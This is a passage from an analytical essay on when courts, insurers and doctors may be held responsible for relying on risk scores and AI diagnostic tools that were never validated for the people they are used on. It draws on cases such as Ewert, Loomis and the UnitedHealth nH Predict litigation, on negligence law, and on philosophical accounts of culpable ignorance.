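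Justice Malcolm Rowe, joined by Justice Suzanne Côté, agreed with the majority about the Charter but not about the statute. In his view, "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record. The service would have to correct the file if it recorded a 98th-percentile score as the 89th, but this part of the act didn't require it to test whether the score was valid. A prisoner who doubted the score's validity could ask a court to review a particular decision. Rowe also asked how finely the service would have to divide its prisoners, such as whether it would need separate results for Métis people, for people living on and off reserves, and for men and women.

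Rowe's question is the reference class problem, and dividing people into narrower groups makes a tool's accuracy harder to estimate. Suppose a study follows 1,000 Indigenous offenders, 300 of whom reoffend, and the tool had flagged 70% of those 300. The margin of error on that 70% is about 5 points either way. Rowe's three distinctions produce eight groups. If the sample divides evenly among them, each group has about 38 reoffenders, and the margin of error for each group is about 15 points.

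The majority didn't answer him directly, but its test suggests a partial answer. A prisoner needs some reason to doubt the tool for people like him, and the research has to be feasible. Ewert had a credible reason to doubt it for Indigenous people as a whole. A prisoner who wanted the service to study a narrower group would presumably need a reason specific to that group, and courts would still have to decide which reasons are good enough.

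*Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026), a study prompted by the Ewert case, examines two tools, the ORAC-PCQ and the LS/CMI, among Indigenous and non-Indigenous men in Quebec's correctional system. It looks at how well the scores predict reoffending and whether individual items work differently for the two groups, which researchers call *differential item functioning*. Unemployment, for example, might be a weaker sign of risk in a man from a community with hardly any jobs. Neither tool is among the five that Ewert challenged, and Quebec's system holds people with sentences of less than two years, while his case was about federal prisoners, who have longer sentences. The study therefore can't settle whether the tools used on him are valid.

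A prison statute imposes the duty in *Ewert* on a public body, so that duty doesn't apply to a private clinic. Whether a doctor who never checks her tool is negligent depends on other law.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerns a similar lack of local evidence. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk from one to ten on three scales. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

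Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. The developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him. Checking them would let a defendant correct a wrong arrest count, but not discover that the formula works badly for people like him. Rowe made a similar distinction in *Ewert* between recording a score correctly and having a valid tool.

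Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that left out gender would misclassify both.

His third argument was that a sentence based on group data is not an individual one. The court agreed that this could be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but it held that a judge may consider the score along with other factors. It required every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment to include a written notice of the limits on its use. The notice should also warn judges that:

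- Northpointe keeps secret how the tool weighs its factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
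- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups is correct if it means that a high score doesn't show that Loomis will reoffend. A judge who treats "high risk" as a fact about him, when it describes people with similar answers, comes close to committing the fallacy of division. But a high score is some reason to expect him to reoffend, unless the judge knows something further about him. The court gave the example of a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision. He will score medium or high on the violence scale even if he has never committed a violent offence.

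The warning about validation is clearer, but hard for a judge to use. A judge who reads that there is no Wisconsin study learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Studies elsewhere had mixed results. A New York study found COMPAS satisfactory for predicting reoffending. In California, a 2007 report could not recommend it for use on individuals, and a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard but its violence scale didn't.

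The court also ruled that the score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis lost partly because his judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. These rules protect defendants from an inaccurate score, but if the other reasons must be sufficient by themselves, it is unclear how much even a very accurate score could improve a sentence.

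The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected judges to use discretion in weighing each defendant's score, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that don't fit the other facts. The state's corrections department predicts its staff will disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The study of bail judges in the previous section is a reason to doubt this safeguard, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

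In both Ewert and Loomis, an institution used a tool that nobody had validated for the people concerned. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, but he won because Canada's parliament had passed a law requiring the prison service to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. Loomis brought only a constitutional claim, which also failed, and he had no comparable statute to rely on. The different outcomes therefore don't show that Canada's court was stricter than Wisconsin's.

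### Individual evidence

Loomis's complaint about group data is related to an older debate about trials. Suppose a rodeo's organizers sue Alfred, a spectator, for the price of a ticket, and their only evidence is that 99% of the crowd didn't pay. A civil claim normally needs only to be more than 50% likely to be true, yet most people think Alfred shouldn't lose on this evidence alone.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a similar case. A taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night. Six out of ten taxis in town that night belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. Thomson argues that Red Cab's share of the taxis makes it the more likely culprit but isn't enough to hold it liable. In her view, a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what happened. A witness who saw a red taxi would provide this, because the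 taxi's colour caused her to believe it was red.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), describe the difference in terms of *sensitivity*, a word they use differently from its meaning in medical testing. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably have said so, but Red Cab would still have had 60% of the taxis. They think courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If courts convicted people because of what the rest of the crowd did, Alfred would be liable whether or not he bought a ticket, so the law would give him no reason to buy one.

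The standard reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer makes in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all evidence relies on generalizations. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. Suppose that 60% of taxis are red, and that tests show a witness identifies taxi colours correctly 80% of the time at night. Her report that the taxi was red multiplies the odds by four, from 6:4 to 24:4, which is a probability of 86%. That calculation uses her past success rate just as it uses the share of red taxis.

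The reply is right that all evidence relies on generalization, so a court can't reject a risk score merely because it comes from a group. But the difference that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher describe remains, because the witness's report depends on which taxi was there and Red Cab's share doesn't.

The strength of evidence is also separate from how much it depends on the individual. A mammogram's result depends heavily on the woman's own body, but in the first section's example a positive result meant only a 9% chance of cancer. The evidence against Alfred would be the same whether or not he paid, but it gives a 99% probability that he did not.

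On this view, a model that reads a patient's scan is more like the witness than like Red Cab's share of the taxis, even though developers trained it on data from other people. Risk scores fall in between. COMPAS uses facts about the defendant, and some of them, such as drug use, may help cause later crimes. But it relies mostly on his criminal history, which he can't improve by behaving well. The argument from incentives is therefore a good reason to limit the role of such scores in punishment. It doesn't apply to a diagnosis, because patients don't choose whether to have a tumour.

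### Health insurers

A health insurer deciding whether to keep paying for a patient's care can usually have someone examine her, so a prediction based on other patients is a poor substitute for individual evidence. Suppose a model predicts that a woman will need 17 days in a nursing home because similar patients needed 17 on average, though some needed 10 and others 30. By the 17th day, staff can see whether she can walk and wash by herself, and the prediction adds little.

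American regulators have adopted roughly this reasoning for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose in place of standard Medicare. A federal rule for coverage from January 2024 requires a plan to judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. In guidance to insurers in February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. But the plan may not end her coverage because of the prediction alone, and must reassess her condition first.

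California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to state-regulated health insurers. A program that helps review claims may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset" and must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances. Only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must also review the program's performance periodically.

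The ban on relying "solely" on group data is weak by itself. Almost any model also uses some facts about the patient, such as her age and diagnosis, so an insurer could argue that the ban doesn't cover its output. Most of the protection has to come from the professional who makes the decision, and the law does little for the patient if that person approves whatever the program suggests.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, allege that it denied care to Medicare Advantage patients by using a program called nH Predict instead of the doctors it had promised. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program to estimate how much care patients will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs include the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken, and they want to represent other policyholders in a class action. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition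 to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) dates the original complaint to November 14, 2023.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which claimed that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for individual circumstances. If it applied to the average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's.

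UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to go ahead, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that clinical staff and physicians make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise. The case therefore depends mainly on whether the staff and physicians made the decisions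 themselves, rather than on how accurate the nH Predict program is.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the program's source code, rules or underlying data. That limit makes sense in a contract dispute, but it will make it harder for the plaintiffs' experts to test how accurate the program was for particular kinds of patients.

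The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that the company's practice changed, but it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. That would require reviewing the patients' condition at the time.

As of August 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. The two sides were still arguing over evidence and over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

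### Duties on developers and users

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with groups more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for predicting reoffending, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, or setting health insurance prices. Under Article 13, the developer's instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Under Article 26, an organization that uses the system must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

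Neither duty applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as those above, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which in the 2024 text include many medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Article 13 should help a doctor most where the developer has measured a deficit, because there is then a figure to disclose. A developer who never tested the system on a group has no such figure, and the article doesn't clearly require a study to produce one. Article 26 includes a duty on input data, which a hospital could meet without knowing how often the output is right for its own patients. The hospital must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and a careful developer could use those to ask for a local validation study.

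Since February 2025, the act has banned using an AI system to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. This ban resembles the demand for individual evidence. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. As in California, much will depend on how courts interpret "solely".

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds, through the tools they use in decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck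 down the wider regulations to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The ruling left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place.

The duty to search for such tools depends on their inputs, so a search can miss the cause of a gap between groups. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input, so a hospital that looked only for race would have found nothing. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but a hospital would probably discover the problem only if it compared the tool's scores with its patients' actual health.

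## When a professional is to blame for not checking local validity

The duties in *Ewert* and the newer health regulations fall mostly on institutions, but the person who acts on a model's output is usually an individual professional. If a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool and her patient is harmed, the patient may ask whether she knew that the tool worked for people like him. Often she won't have checked. Whether she is to blame depends on which check she left out, because some take a minute and others are more than any single doctor could do.

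### Three checks and who can make them

A *site check* tests whether the tool works at this hospital, with its patients, staff and equipment. A *fit check* tests whether the developer built the tool for patients like this one and tested it on them. A *contradiction check* is a search for anything known about the patient that conflicts with the output, such as a decisive fact that the tool couldn't take into account.

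Checking local validity requires a local validation study, which usually needs many more patients than one clinician sees. The hospital has the records and can pay someone to analyse them. It is unfair to blame a doctor for not doing a study she had no means to do. But she can ask the hospital in a single email whether it has done one, so she may be to blame for not asking.

The clinician is the best person to check whether a tool suits the patient, because the hospital doesn't know in advance who will come in. Suppose a tool was built to find tumours on chest X-rays of adults who were standing up. A doctor can see that her patient is 15, or that he was too ill to stand. But she needs to know the tool's limits, and she can't if the developer doesn't publish them or if the hospital keeps the instructions in its purchasing office. The hospital can make part of the check unnecessary by programming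 the system to reject images of children. If it could easily have done so, and instead left every doctor to remember the age limit, it shares the blame when one forgets.

Only someone who knows the patient can make the contradiction check. If the tool reports a clear X-ray but the patient has lost ten kilos and is coughing up blood, the doctor doesn't need statistics about the tool to see that the symptoms are unexplained. She can order a CT scan instead of overriding the tool, which professionals on average do badly. The scan provides new evidence about the patient and may show whether the tool was right.

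A doctor who runs her own practice and buys the tool herself has the same responsibilities as a hospital, but she doesn't have a hospital's records and can't do a study. She can ask the developer for results from similar practices. If there are none, she can decline to buy the tool or use it only in addition to her usual methods.

### When an omitted check is blameworthy

Four things affect whether someone is to blame for not finding out that a tool was unreliable: whether she had a duty to find out, whether she could get the information, whether getting it would have been too burdensome, and whether there was a warning sign.

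The duty to check comes from a person's role. A surgeon has to confirm which kidney she is removing, and a visitor to the ward doesn't, even if he has read the patient's chart. A person who has the duty but lacks access to the information can only ask for it.

How large a burden is reasonable depends on how much harm the check might prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. English courts don't use the formula as a test, but Berz notes that they weigh the same factors.

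Suppose a local validation study would cost £100,000. There is a 5% chance that the tool performs so badly at this hospital that it causes £3 million of avoidable harm a year among 10,000 patients, and the study would reveal this in time to prevent it. The expected saving is 5% of £3 million, or £150,000, so the hospital should do the study. If a doctor who sees 500 of those patients did her own study, the expected saving would be only £7,500. Her study would cost about as much as the hospital's, because she would need the same number of ill patients to measure the tool's sensitivity. By this reasoning she has no duty to do a study, but she has a duty to ask about one, because asking takes almost no effort.

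Berz doubts that anyone can make such calculations for AI, because the people who would make them can't see the training data or how the model works. This objection seems too strong. A hospital can roughly estimate the risk without knowing how a tool works. The uneven results of Epic's first sepsis model at nine hospitals are some evidence that poor local performance is not a remote possibility.

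A professional has to do more after seeing a warning sign. Suppose the developer reports a sensitivity of 90%, and a doctor notices that the tool missed three of her last ten patients with tumours. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time, so this doesn't show that anything is wrong. She still has good reason to tell the hospital, which can find out whether other doctors have seen the same.

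A hospital should check that a tool works at its own site without waiting for a warning sign, just as it would test a new scanner. An individual doctor may reasonably assume that the hospital has tested the tool, but that assumption is often careless if there is a warning sign.

### Whether ignorance is an excuse

A doctor who harms a patient by omitting a check usually doesn't realize it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know about the danger because he hadn't read the recent issue of his medical journal that described it. Smith distinguishes the *benighting act*, in which someone passes up a chance to learn something, from the *unwitting act*, in which he later does harm because he didn't learn it. She asks whether such a person is to blame for the harm or only for the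 earlier failure.

Two doctors might both fail to ask whether their hospital tested a tool. One never meets a patient for whom the tool fails, and the other misses a tumour. If people are to blame only for the benighting act, which here is the failure to ask, the two doctors are equally to blame, although only the second is likely to face a lawsuit.

Gideon Rosen reaches a more radical conclusion in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). He argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance, and that she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy failure to inform herself. If that failure also came from ignorance, the same question arises about the earlier ignorance. Suppose a doctor relied on a tool because she didn't know it had a weakness. She didn't know because she never asked, and she never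 asked because she assumed the hospital tests everything it buys. She assumed this because she had skipped a training session that she thought would only cover how to log in.

On Rosen's view, this chain leads to blame only if at some point she didn't do something she knew she ought to do, all things considered. He thinks we can seldom be confident that this happened, because from the outside a person who acts against her own judgement looks much like one who has talked herself into a different judgement. So we should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

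William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that, even without a knowing failure, people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, if faults such as laziness or overconfidence kept them ignorant. The doctor who skipped the training might then be to blame even though she never suspected she was missing something important.

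FitzPatrick's view seems to fit professionals better. Patients can't investigate the tool, so they depend on the doctor and hospital to have done so. If doctors were fully excused whenever a question never occurred to them, the least curious doctors would be the hardest to blame. Rosen's argument is still a useful warning against judging in hindsight. After a tumour has gone undetected, the question the doctor should have asked is obvious, but beforehand she had many tools and many possible questions about each.

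Rosen's test is also hard to apply to organizations. One hospital employee may know that no study exists, and another may know that doctors use the tool every day, while nobody knows both. Perhaps no individual then knowingly failed, even though the staff had all the necessary information between them. *Ewert* was simpler because the prison service had acknowledged the lack of research years earlier.

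### English negligence law

Courts don't have to settle this dispute, because the *standard of care* in negligence is objective. A doctor must take the care that a reasonably competent member of her profession would take, and it is no defence that she never thought of the risk.

In England, the main test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the staff neither gave him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to do either. The hospital won, because a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one.

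The law excuses ignorance that nobody could have avoided. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant had seeped into glass containers of anaesthetic through invisible cracks, and two patients were left paralysed. The hospital wasn't liable because the profession didn't know of this danger when the operations took place in 1947. Few hospitals could now claim that the profession doesn't know about distribution shift.

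Berz applies these rules to AI and concludes that better average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow a model. She thinks such a duty can arise only if three conditions hold:

- The use of the tool is lawful, which includes regulatory approval and the patient's informed consent.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed the tool.
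- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool produced this output, for example from a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

If a tool meets these conditions, a doctor may still depart from its advice, but she has to explain why. A good explanation would be that the patient was outside the group the tool is meant for, or that he refused its use after hearing the relevant information, but unease about AI would not be enough.

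A doctor who follows an endorsed tool is normally acting within reasonable practice. However, Berz thinks that relying on the tool could be negligent if nobody has validated it for the patient's group, such as a racial minority or people with a rare condition. It could also be negligent to ignore other evidence about the patient or a saliency map that doesn't fit the diagnosis. In effect, the doctor remains responsible for checking whether the tool's result holds for the particular patient, because the endorsement covers the tool in general.

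Berz also distinguishes between a tool known to be less reliable for a patient's group and one that nobody has tested on that group. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. If the tool is known to be less reliable for the patient's group, the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis may be such a risk. If nobody has tested it on that group, there may be no duty to tell him, since no one knows of a specific risk. This result is uncomfortable because a hospital could avoid having to disclose a risk by not testing for it. A patient might well consider it significant that the tool hasn't been tested on people like him.

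Rules of evidence could reduce this advantage. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence and more sceptically on the employer's because the employer had failed to make noise measurements that the law required. Berz wants courts to reason similarly when a hospital fails to keep records of how it used an AI system. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that never validated its tool, but only if it had a duty to validate it. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because the defendant had no duty to keep it.

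### Objections to Berz

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predict that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require doctors to use it in some areas of diagnosis. They worry that doctors would then lose their skills, and that nobody would be able to correct the machine if its accuracy later declined. The State of Oregon's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* also expects AI to change what the law requires, saying it will "undoubtedly advance the standard of care".

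In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court required a better method before the profession had adopted it. A young woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors hadn't tested for it earlier because the profession didn't routinely test people under 40, in whom the disease is very rare. The court held them negligent because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. Other courts have seldom followed this decision, but *Bolitho* gives English courts a similar power. If a tool missed 5% of tumours in patients like those at a hospital, and the hospital's doctors missed 20%, it would be hard to find a logical basis for ignoring the tool, whether or not NICE had endorsed it.

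Berz's position is closer to that of Froomkin's group than it first appears. She accepts that a tool could become part of ordinary competent practice as doctors come to rely on it, and Froomkin's group is predicting what happens once a tool has been shown to be superior. They differ mainly on whether evidence of accuracy can be enough without an interpretable output.

The requirement for an interpretable output is the weakest part of Berz's framework. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not whether it used them correctly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps could look sensible to a doctor while revealing almost nothing about how the network produced its output. Berz accepts that such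 tools can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

Medicine also doesn't usually demand this kind of understanding. Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it did. An explanation can still help with the contradiction check. If a map highlights the patient's shoulder, that is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer. But a map that highlights the lung is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, and it can't replace a test of how often the tool is right for similar patients.

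Under Berz's rules, a doctor who declines an endorsed tool because it doesn't suit her patients needs evidence, such as a demonstrated mismatch between them and the people the tool was built for. If the hospital has never done a study, she may have to use a tool that she has sensible doubts about. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected a similar burden of proof in *Ewert*. It would be fairer to accept the lack of a study as a reason for declining the tool, as long as she can say why her patients might differ and she uses an accepted method instead.

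### American malpractice law

In the United States, too, the standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors do, so the law gives doctors more protection when they follow established practice. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual drug for a patient's migraines. If the doctor prescribes it and it harms him, she is probably liable, because she departed from standard treatment. If she prescribes the standard drug and that harms him, she probably isn't liable, even if the AI was right. She is therefore legally safest if she follows the AI only when it confirms what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a tool that is better than standard care.

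This could change if following AI became common practice, though as of mid-2024 no court had directly decided how AI affects the standard. Jurors may already be more lenient than the current standard. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave descriptions of such cases to 2,000 American adults. The participants generally thought it reasonable for a doctor to follow an AI's unusual recommendation, even when it led to harm. But judges dismiss some cases, most others settle, and jurors hear expert witnesses before deciding the rest.

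Courts also haven't decided whether a doctor must find out how a tool was validated before relying on it. If experts testify that competent doctors ask this, a doctor who didn't ask is likely to be found negligent. If hardly any doctors ask, custom may protect those who don't, unless a court finds the custom itself negligent, as the court did in *Helling*.

A hospital may be liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and sometimes of independent doctors it presents as its own. It can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing staff. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a hospital has to look into an AI tool's record before adopting it and review its performance afterwards.

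*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, shows why courts may hesitate to require local checks. The New Mexico Court of Appeals left open whether a hospital has a duty to investigate the devices its surgeons use. It thought such a duty would be unwise if hospitals merely repeated the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with far less data, because they might reach wrong conclusions. A local study of an AI tool does more than repeat the FDA's work, since approval can't show how the tool performs at a particular hospital. But the court's concern about small amounts of data applies fully to a hospital that sees only a few relevant cases a year.

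### What regulators and accreditors expect

Courts use professional guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Such guidance also makes it harder for a doctor or hospital to claim that the question never came up.

American guidance gives hospitals the main responsibility for checking that an AI tool works locally. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians and companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals find out whether a tool has been tested on the populations they serve, and make sure it is suitably tuned or tested on local data. It also recommends that they monitor a tool more often the more directly it affects patient care, and teach staff about each tool's limitations. A hospital that keeps a known limitation from its doctors is therefore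 not following the guidance.

These recommendations are voluntary, and so is the certification based on them that the Joint Commission began offering in June 2026. According to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), it covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate individual tools. Hackensack Meridian in New Jersey was the first health system to earn it. Its chief digital officer told Digital Health Insights that the assessor picked one tool, asked for the data the health system had used to evaluate it, and interviewed the people who use it (*Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026). This is a good way to find out whether a study exists and whether doctors have heard of it, but the certificate doesn't mean that every tool works for a given patient.

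Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect the 2025 recommendations to affect lawsuits even though they aren't binding. A doctor could cite the recommendations to argue that validation was the hospital's job. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a hospital that can't afford to comply would be in a difficult position, although a court might take its resources into account.

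Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of hospitals should each check the local validity of AI tools. Hospitals can rely on state licences instead of testing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI in this way. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet tools, which the Trump administration opposes. Central testing would be especially useful for small groups of patients, but it couldn't fully replace local studies.

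Guidance for doctors differs more. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) covers all three checks. Before using AI, a doctor must be satisfied that it is safe and suitable for the patient. As far as is reasonably practicable, she should check each output and confirm that it is appropriate for the patient. If neither her employer nor a professional body has endorsed the tool, she must take "reasonable steps" to assure herself that it is safe and suitable. The council also says that a tool's data should be relevant to the doctor's patient group, but it doesn't say how she should find this out. A reasonable reading is that she can rely on an endorsement for the site check unless she has reason to doubt it.

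The General Medical Council, Britain's medical regulator, divides responsibility more explicitly in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. It holds people who create, test or update a tool responsible for that work even once doctors are using it, and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with it. It also says doctors should discuss the tool's uncertainties and limitations with patients, and raise concerns if they think it may put patients at risk. Complaints about AI are still rare. The council received six, involving five doctors, in the first half of 2026 (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

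American medical boards, which license doctors but can't regulate AI directly, have put more of the burden on doctors. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). TechTarget reports that, under this policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reads the policy as leaving responsibility with doctors even if the hospital supplied the tool.

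In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a group that will draft new recommendations, particularly for tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. If no clinician sees the patient, there may be nobody to make the contradiction check, so the tool's developer or the clinic that offers it would have to find another way to catch such errors.

### Four doctors and one tool

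Suppose four doctors at different hospitals use the same tool, which sorts chest X-rays into "clear" and "suspicious". Each relies on a "clear" result for a 30-year-old woman who has a lung tumour, and her treatment begins months late.

- Dr. Amin's hospital has never validated the tool, and she never asked whether it had.
- Dr. Brandt's hospital has validated it, but only on patients over 40. The summary on the hospital's website states this, and she hasn't read it.
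- Dr. Costa knows that the tool misses 30% of tumours in women under 40, while radiologists miss 15%. She is in a hurry and relies on it anyway.
- Dr. Doyle's hospital found the same deficit and kept it secret. When she asked, a manager told her that the tool had passed its tests.

| | Rosen: blame requires a knowing failure | FitzPatrick: blame for avoidable ignorance | Berz's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
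| Dr. Amin | Not to blame if it never occurred to her to ask | To blame if she could reasonably have been expected to ask | Probably protected if a body such as NICE endorsed the tool for such patients |
| Dr. Brandt | Not to blame unless she knew she ought to read the summary | Probably to blame | Possibly negligent |
| Dr. Costa | To blame if she acted against her own judgement | To blame | Probably negligent, and may have had to tell the patient |
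| Dr. Doyle | Not to blame, but anyone who knowingly hid the results is | Not to blame, but the hospital's managers are | Probably not negligent, and a court may hold the secrecy against the hospital |

Dr. Amin could be to blame and still not be liable, because the patient also has to prove that the failure to check caused the harm. If a study had found that the tool caught 90% of tumours in women the patient's age, the hospital would probably have kept using it, and it would still have missed this tumour. Without a study, nobody knows whether the tool misses an acceptable 10% of tumours in these women or many more. The hospital is largely responsible for this uncertainty, so it seems fairer to hold it against the hospital than against the patient.

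Every patient belongs to some group that a study left out, such as left-handed people, and Dr. Brandt can't be at fault every time. The difficulty is deciding which omissions matter. She had a specific reason for caution here because the study had an age limit, and tumours are rarer in younger patients and may look different. She should have asked a radiologist to read the image as well as using the tool. In a remote clinic with no radiologist until Monday, it could be reasonable to rely on the tool over the weekend, as long as a radiologist read the image on Monday.

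Dr. Costa's case is the clearest, but only because radiologists miss fewer tumours in young women than the tool does. If they missed 35%, relying on the tool would be the better choice despite its known deficit, although she might still have to tell the patient about the deficit. Rosen's view also becomes less decisive if the details change slightly. If Dr. Costa had read about the deficit a year ago and forgotten it, she wouldn't have knowingly done wrong by relying on the tool, but most patients would still expect her to have made a note of it.

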